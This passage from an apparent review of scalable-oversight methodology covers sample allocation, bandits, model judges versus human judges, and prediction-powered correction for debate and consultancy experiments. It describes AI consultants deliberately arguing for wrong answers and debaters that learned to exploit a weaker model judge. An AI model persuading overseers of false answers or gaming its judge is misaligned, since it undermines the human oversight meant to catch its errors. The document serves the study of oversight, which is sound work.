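For right-or-wrong verdicts, σ is √[p(1 − p)], which changes little unless accuracy is close to 100%. If two protocols have accuracies of 84% and 74%, the rule assigns 55% of the judgments to the less accurate one, which lowers the variance of the difference by less than 1% compared with an even split. The rule can help more within consultancy, where accuracy depends on whether the consultant is honest. If judges are right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones, σ is 0.22 for honest consultants and 0.49 for dishonest ones. Dishonest consultants should then get 69% of the judgments, which lowers the variance of average accuracy by 13% compared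 with an even split. If sessions with dishonest consultants cost twice as much, their share falls to 61%.

The team then has to calculate accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and average the two. Counting correct verdicts across both groups would give 71% instead of 77.5%, because the difficult cases are over-represented.

Judges may notice that most consultants are lying. A judge who rejected every consultant's answer would score 69%. Suppose growing suspicion lowers accuracy with honest consultants from 95% to 88% and raises it with dishonest ones from 60% to 72%. The average of the two becomes 80%, which is 2.5 points too high. With 200 consultancies, the uneven split reduces the standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.5, so the bias is far larger than the gain in precision. The gain is even smaller in a comparison with debate, where the variance of the difference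 falls by about 7%.

Withholding feedback, as Khan and colleagues did after training, should slow this learning, but judges can still recognize a bad argument without it. Giving each person only one consultancy would prevent the learning. That makes sense if the study already uses a new person for every judgment. Otherwise, screening the extra people would usually cost more than the uneven split saves, so an even split is better for most teams.

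Assigning more judgments where the variance is higher works better when the things being judged cannot learn from the allocation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a second model's uncertainty to choose which of a tested model's answers experts would label. It reached the same precision with an average of 22.9% less labeling budget. An oversight team could try something similar by choosing more questions on which a model judge is unsure and correcting for the oversampling in the analysis.

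Variances estimated from early data can also be misleading. If the first ten judges with honest consultants all answer correctly, the estimated σ is zero, and the rule would allocate no further judgments to that condition. The team should set a minimum share of judgments for each condition.

### Choosing a winner among many protocols

A team testing eight versions of debate may mainly want to know which is best. Equal allocation gives the worst version as many judgments as each of the two leading versions. A bandit method shifts judgments toward the versions that are doing well. The name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play next.

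Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, tested this idea on WMT, an annual competition in which people score machine translations. They replayed about 290,000 human scores from 37 evaluations held between 2023 and 2025. Each translation system first received five scores. Each later score went to a system chosen with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader was twice as likely to get it as the runner-up.

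Agreement between the resulting ranking and the one from all the data was measured with more weight on the top places, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over different budgets, the bandit method reached 0.95 and equal allocation 0.92. A comparison method that could look ahead at the real scores also reached only 0.95, so the bandit method had little room to improve.

The organizers of WMT (2026) then planned to use dynamic sampling in the live competition, so that people could evaluate every submitted system without automatic scores first eliminating the weak ones. Their announcement said the method would gradually sample weaker systems less. *In the Blind* (2026), which reanalyzed the results, reports 102,060 scored items from 48 systems. The competition is the clearest recent example of this design with human evaluators, but the 0.95 comes from the simulation, and it measures a better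 ranking for the same money. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that methods with a fixed budget redistribute spending without reducing it.

Bandits are less suitable for estimating how much better one protocol is than another. Suppose a team spreads 800 judgments over eight protocols in proportion to 1 ÷ rank. The leader gets about 294, the runner-up 147 and the last protocol 37, instead of the 100 each would get from an even split. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the top two falls from 5.7 points to 4.0, but for the difference between the first and the last it rises to 7.0. If the last protocol is ordinary consultancy, the team has chosen a winner but has a poor estimate of its advantage over that baseline. With only two protocols, giving the leader 80% of the judgments increases the variance of the difference by 56% compared with an even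 split.

Starting with only five judgments per protocol also causes trouble when each judgment is simply right or wrong. If all eight protocols are 80% accurate, there is a 38% chance that at least one gets no more than two of its first five right. The bandit would then mostly avoid that protocol and might never correct the mistake. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that some adaptive methods do worse than equal allocation on small budgets. An advantage isn't guaranteed with AI systems either, where each trial is cheap. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), adaptive methods needed fewer trials overall but had no significant advantage on one set of test prompts.

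Khan and colleagues used a related method with model judges, ranking 20 versions of their AI debaters in a Swiss-style tournament, in which each result helps determine the next pairings. Each debater played four matches instead of facing all 19 others, which saved computation. The human judges still followed a fixed plan.

### Correcting the results of a bandit

Plain averages can mislead after a bandit study because a protocol that does badly early on by chance gets few later judgments to correct its average. One correction weights each judgment by the inverse of the probability of assigning it to the protocol it went to. A judgment assigned with 10% probability then counts five times as much as one assigned with 50% probability. This works only if the team records these probabilities and never lets one reach zero. It also makes the estimates less precise, since a few judgments can carry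 very large weights.

Protocols may also get different questions. When Zouhar and colleagues put easy texts first, systems that received few scores had an unfair advantage, and the bandit's score fell from 0.95 to 0.85. They then fitted a model in which each score was the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random error, and used it to fill in the missing scores. This raised the bandit's score to 0.90.

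Practice can create the same kind of bias. Suppose two equally good protocols each get 100 judgments in the first half of a study, but one gets 160 of the 200 judgments in the second half. If practice makes judges 8 points more accurate in the second half, that protocol will appear 2.6 points better overall. Comparing the protocols within each half removes this difference. Judges' standards may also change as the study drops weak protocols, a risk that Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge for translation.

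The safest plan is to use the bandit only to choose a protocol. The team can then compare the winner with the baseline on fresh questions, using equal numbers of judgments and ignoring the earlier results. This costs more, but the final estimate needs no special correction.

### Extra judges for disputed questions

When a study needs a panel's verdict on every question, it can save money by asking two judges first and adding a third only if they disagree. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, disagree on 32% of questions. The team then needs an average of 2.32 judgments per question instead of three, a saving of 23%. The majority verdict is the same because a third judge cannot overturn two who agree. This is useful for building an answer key or for testing a protocol in which a panel makes the decision.

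Judges' confidence can also indicate which questions need more judgments. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and those verdicts were 94% accurate. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the less confident verdicts must have been about 77% accurate. Sending only the questions with less confident verdicts to two more judges would take an average of 1.7 judgments per question.

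Extra judgments bias the measure of average accuracy if the team includes them in it. Suppose judges are 85% accurate on every question under debate, but under consultancy they are 95% accurate on half the questions and 55% on the rest, or 75% on average. Two people judge each question, and if they disagree, three more people judge it. The table shows what different ways of averaging would give in a very large study.

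| Method | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| All judgments counted equally | 85% | 70.8% | 14.2 points |
| An average for each question, then across questions | 90.4% | 77.0% | 13.3 points |
| Only the first two judgments of each question | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

Counting all judgments equally gives too much weight to the hard questions in consultancy, because judges disagree on them more often and each disagreement brings in extra judges. Averaging within each question first corrects this but biases the accuracy estimate upward. When the first two judges are both right, the question keeps a perfect score, even though a later judge might have been wrong. When they disagree, the extra judges usually raise the score from 50% toward the judges' true accuracy.

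Averaging first does work if the decision to collect more judgments doesn't depend on the first results. *In the Blind* used it on the WMT data, where 19.2% of the pairs of system and text segment had more than one score. When disagreement triggers the extra judgments, the simplest solution is to measure accuracy from the first two and use the rest only for the panel's verdict. A team that wants to use every judgment to measure accuracy can also send a random fifth of the undisputed questions to three more judges and count each of those extra judgments five times. This reduces the saving, so it is worthwhile only if the team needs the extra precision.

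## Supplementing human judgments with cheaper ones

Better allocation reduces the number of human judgments needed, but each one still costs several dollars. A model judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person, costs far less. At the 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6, it can read a 900-word transcript and its instructions (about 2,000 tokens) and write a 300-token verdict for about 2 cents, whereas each human judgment in Khan and colleagues' study cost an estimated $5.40 in wages.

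### What model judges make affordable

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in place of people throughout, to cut costs and test ideas faster. They made about five million model calls across nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images, with 128 questions per task. Having people judge each question once under debate and once under consultancy would have cost about $12,400 in wages at $5.40 per judgment, and the team would have had to pay again for every variation.

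Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Changing the number of turns or choosing the best of several drafts made little difference.

Model judges also let researchers test more questions. Khan and colleagues compared protocols on 400 questions with model judges and on 47 with human judges. The larger set reduces the error from sampling questions by about two-thirds, but only for conclusions about model judges.

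*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used only model judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy of that model criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles all had answers that software could check.

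Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognizing correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions and the judges often failed to check the critics' claims. In one case, the critic correctly identified that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge accepted the solution on the false grounds that the program handled zero as a special case.

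The explanation rests on only five pairings, and the results depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, one 14-point gain shrank to 7. Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. Measuring the effect of rebuttals on people could take about 1,800 judgments per protocol, so a team might reasonably use the model result to decide which version to try on people first. It would still need human judgments to find out whether people can do without rebuttals.

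### How model judges differ from people

Khan and colleagues had both people and models judge debates, so their results show what would have happened if they had used only models.

| | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in debate | 88% | 76% |
| Accuracy in consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Confidence in debate | Too low | Too high |
| Effect of questioning the debaters | None | Lower accuracy |
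| Accuracy in debate after pooling several verdicts | 95–98% | About 4 points higher than for one verdict |

Model and human judges both did better with debate, but the advantage was 22 points for models and 10 for people. A team that planned a human study from the model results would buy about 70 judgments per protocol. That would give it 36% power to detect the 10-point difference, which takes about 218 judgments per protocol to detect reliably.

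The difference in confidence between people and models matters if a team uses confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict while leaving it more than 98% confident. A standard correction for this difference is unlikely to work, because people's confidence also varies between studies. The human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the COVID-19 study, were overconfident.

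The result on questioning is harder to interpret. People asked their own questions in the human sessions, while GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions in the sessions with model judges. The models' accuracy may have fallen because the questions were poor or because the longer transcripts confused the judges.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether people would rank debaters as models do. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the stronger player should win more often. With models as judges, their best debater was rated 141, a version of Claude 2.1 was rated 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 was rated −60. Human judges got similar results with the two weaker debaters, even though the gap between those two debaters was more than twice the gap between Claude and the best debater. The researchers concluded that people and models probably differ in what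 persuades them.

This evidence is only suggestive. The 519 human judgments covered two debaters, each in debate and consultancy, or about 130 judgments per combination if the split was even. With so few, a difference in accuracy of up to about ten points between the debaters could easily have gone unnoticed. People also never judged the two debaters against each other.

Adding more model judges does not solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By the design-effect formula, 32 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones.

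In some settings, people and models respond to debate in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues analyzed more than 75,000 model decisions alongside their 507 human ones. People started at 41% accuracy and gained 16 points after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068) and GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044). The models had less room to improve, but a team that tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that debate was harmful.

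### How much agreement is enough

A model can be as accurate as people and still be a poor substitute for them, because it may reach different verdicts on the same cases. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates and people after 70.1%, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims (0.7² + 0.3²). In consultancy, where people were right 60% of the time, agreement was 52.2%, which is about the level expected by chance if the model was equally accurate.

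The researchers also gave the model personas that matched their participants' backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised agreement to 64.7% in consultancy but left it at 66.1% in debate. Across all four conditions, agreement ranged from 52% to 68%.

For planning, the useful figure is ρ, here the correlation between whether the person is right and whether the model is right. If both have accuracy p and there are two possible answers,

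**ρ = 1 − (share of verdicts that differ) ÷ [2p(1 − p)]**

With 32% disagreement and 70% accuracy, ρ is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.24. The model's verdict is therefore a weak predictor of whether a person will judge the same claim correctly.

### Correcting the model's average

Prediction-powered inference combines many model verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. In an oversight experiment, it would work like this:

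1. The model judges every debate in a large set.
2. People judge a random sample of the same debates.
3. The team compares the model's accuracy with people's accuracy on that sample.
4. It adds the difference to the model's accuracy on the remaining debates.

Suppose people judge 100 debates and get 80% right, while the model gets 74% of the same debates right. On 1,000 other debates, the model is 70% accurate. The model scored six points lower than people on the shared sample, so adding six points to its 70% gives a corrected estimate of 76% for human accuracy. This is below 80% because the model did better on the shared sample than on the other debates, which suggests that the sample was easier.

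*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any number of human and model verdicts, as long as both samples come from the same population. It can still be less precise than the human results alone. With many model verdicts, its variance is (d − b²) ÷ n, where d is the share of verdicts on which people and the model disagree, b is the difference in their accuracy, and n is the number of human judgments. For the COVID-19 debates, that gives 0.32 ÷ n, which is larger than the 0.21 ÷ n from using only the human scores.

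A 2024 version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the model less weight when it predicts people poorly:

**estimate = H + λ × (M₁ − M₀)**

H is people's accuracy on the sample, M₀ is the model's accuracy on the same sample, and M₁ is its accuracy on the other debates. The basic method sets λ to 1. With many model verdicts, the best λ is ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores and divided by that of the model's scores. The variance then approaches

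**σ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n**

where σ² is the variance of a single human score. In the example, a ρ of 0.24 gives a λ of about 0.2, so the estimate moves only from 80% to 79.2%.

The saving in human judgments is ρ². The table shows how it depends on agreement when people and the model are both 70% accurate.

| Agreement | ρ | Human judgments saved |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0 | none |
| 68% | 0.24 | 6% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 27% |
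| 87% | 0.69 | 48% |
| 95% | 0.88 | 78% |

At the 68% agreement in the COVID-19 debates, the method would save about 25 of 448 human judgments, or about $150 at $6.09 each. It would save almost nothing in consultancy, where agreement was near chance, so the total saving for comparing the two protocols would be under 3%. With a ρ of 0.7, it would save about half of the judgments. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction likewise beats human-only evaluation only for some combinations of the LLM judge's error rates and the accuracy being measured.

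Even a perfect model could not always reach a ρ of 0.7. When two people read the same debate and only one gets it right, nothing in the transcript can predict which one. If each debate has one human judgment, a model that uses only the transcript can save at most a fraction equal to the intraclass correlation between people's scores on the same transcript. At the value of 0.2 assumed earlier, the limit is 20%.

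Each extra model verdict costs about 34 cents, including about 32 cents for a three-round AI debate with one draft per argument. With n human judgments and N extra debates, the share of human judgments saved is ρ² × N ÷ (n + N). If ρ were 0.7, a team could match the precision of 448 human judgments with about 283 human judgments and 850 extra debates. The cost would fall from about $2,730 to $2,010, a saving of 26% instead of the roughly half possible if extra debates were free and unlimited. At a ρ of 0.24, adding one extra debate for every human judgment would cost about $148 and save only $77 on human judgments.

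With human debaters, each extra transcript would cost about $27 in wages, so the method would rarely be worth the expense. It also requires enough new questions for the extra debates.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A team can accept the model's verdict when the model is confident and ask people about the rest, instead of correcting an average. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence threshold. In that paper, models compared pairs of texts, such as two chatbot replies, to predict which one most people would prefer.

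The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people. The method uses a calibration set of about 500 human-labeled cases to test thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate, allowing for chance, and it selects the last threshold before that limit exceeds 15%. The selected threshold meets the target with 90% probability, assuming that new cases resemble the calibration set.

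Since models tend to be overconfident, the researchers measured confidence in a new way. They showed the model examples of several annotators' choices, asked it to imitate each annotator, and averaged the results. With GPT-4, this halved the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

The method tried cheap models first, passed uncertain cases to stronger ones, and gave no verdict if the strongest was still unsure. On a set of chatbot conversations, it met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 63% of cases. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues did not send the cases without a verdict to people, but a team that needs a verdict on every case could.

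The calibration set makes this method unattractive for a small experiment. If a team needs 10,000 verdicts, people would give about 4,000 of them, including the 500 for calibration. If it needs 1,000, people would still give about 684. A study with 448 debates would not have enough cases to finish calibrating.

The errors are also too large for comparing protocols. If the model covers 63% of cases and disagrees with people on 15% of those, measured accuracy could be off by more than nine points, which is about the size of debate's advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in consultancy stayed fairly low even when they kept only its most confident verdicts. Routing by confidence is better suited to screening questions or labeling large datasets.

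Later work combines routing with statistical correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites extensions from 2024 to 2026 that let researchers choose cases for human labeling as results arrive. A simple version would send people every uncertain case and a random tenth of the confident ones, then count each sampled confident case ten times to correct for the uneven sampling.

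### Asking experts to rule answers out

Specialists' time often costs more than judges' time. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists an easier question. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not cardiovascular.

Each of K possible answers belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the team picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

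The team can then estimate an AI system's accuracy from the questions on which the specialist answered no. A correct answer never matches the one ruled out, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, then

**estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)**

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2).

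Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A rulings, where K is the number of options and A is the true accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 rulings. If a full answer takes a specialist half an hour, each ruling must then take less than eight minutes to save money. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it would take 71 rulings to match one full answer, so at the same half hour per full answer, each ruling would have to take under 25 seconds.

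Yin and colleagues tested the method on public datasets. They also combined rulings with full answers, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the combination reduced the standard deviation of estimated accuracy from 0.96 points to 0.73. A team using only full answers would need 73% more of them to get the same improvement, but the combination used K − 1 rulings for every full answer. On financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate from rulings alone had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 from full answers.

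The researchers generated all the rulings from known answers rather than asking specialists. The results therefore confirm the statistics but don't show how long a ruling takes or how often specialists make mistakes. Mistakes could matter a lot, because a one-point error in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16 options.

The method would not help with most debate experiments, because they offer only two answers and ruling out one identifies the other. It is more promising for sandwiching experiments with multiple-choice questions, where a team wants to know how often people working with a model answer correctly and no single specialist can settle every question.

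### Measuring how people are misled

All of these methods still need human participants when the aim is to study how people make mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that inattention contributed to a quarter of people's errors in debate, and a model that reads every word will not reproduce those errors. Telling a model to imitate a person doesn't ensure that it makes the person's mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, models given participants' personas reached 78.5% accuracy in debate, more than eight percentage points above the participants.

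A correction based on one set of debaters may also fail with another. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them during training. The resulting arguments might fool people less often than they fool the model, or more often if they exploit a shared weakness. The team would need new human judgments to find out, because the earlier comparison between people and the model used different arguments.

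The most useful human judgments for this purpose come from sessions in which an AI argues for a wrong answer. In 140 of the COVID-19 study's consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these sessions (95% interval about 41% to 58%, if the sessions were independent). At $6.09 each, the sessions cost about $850.
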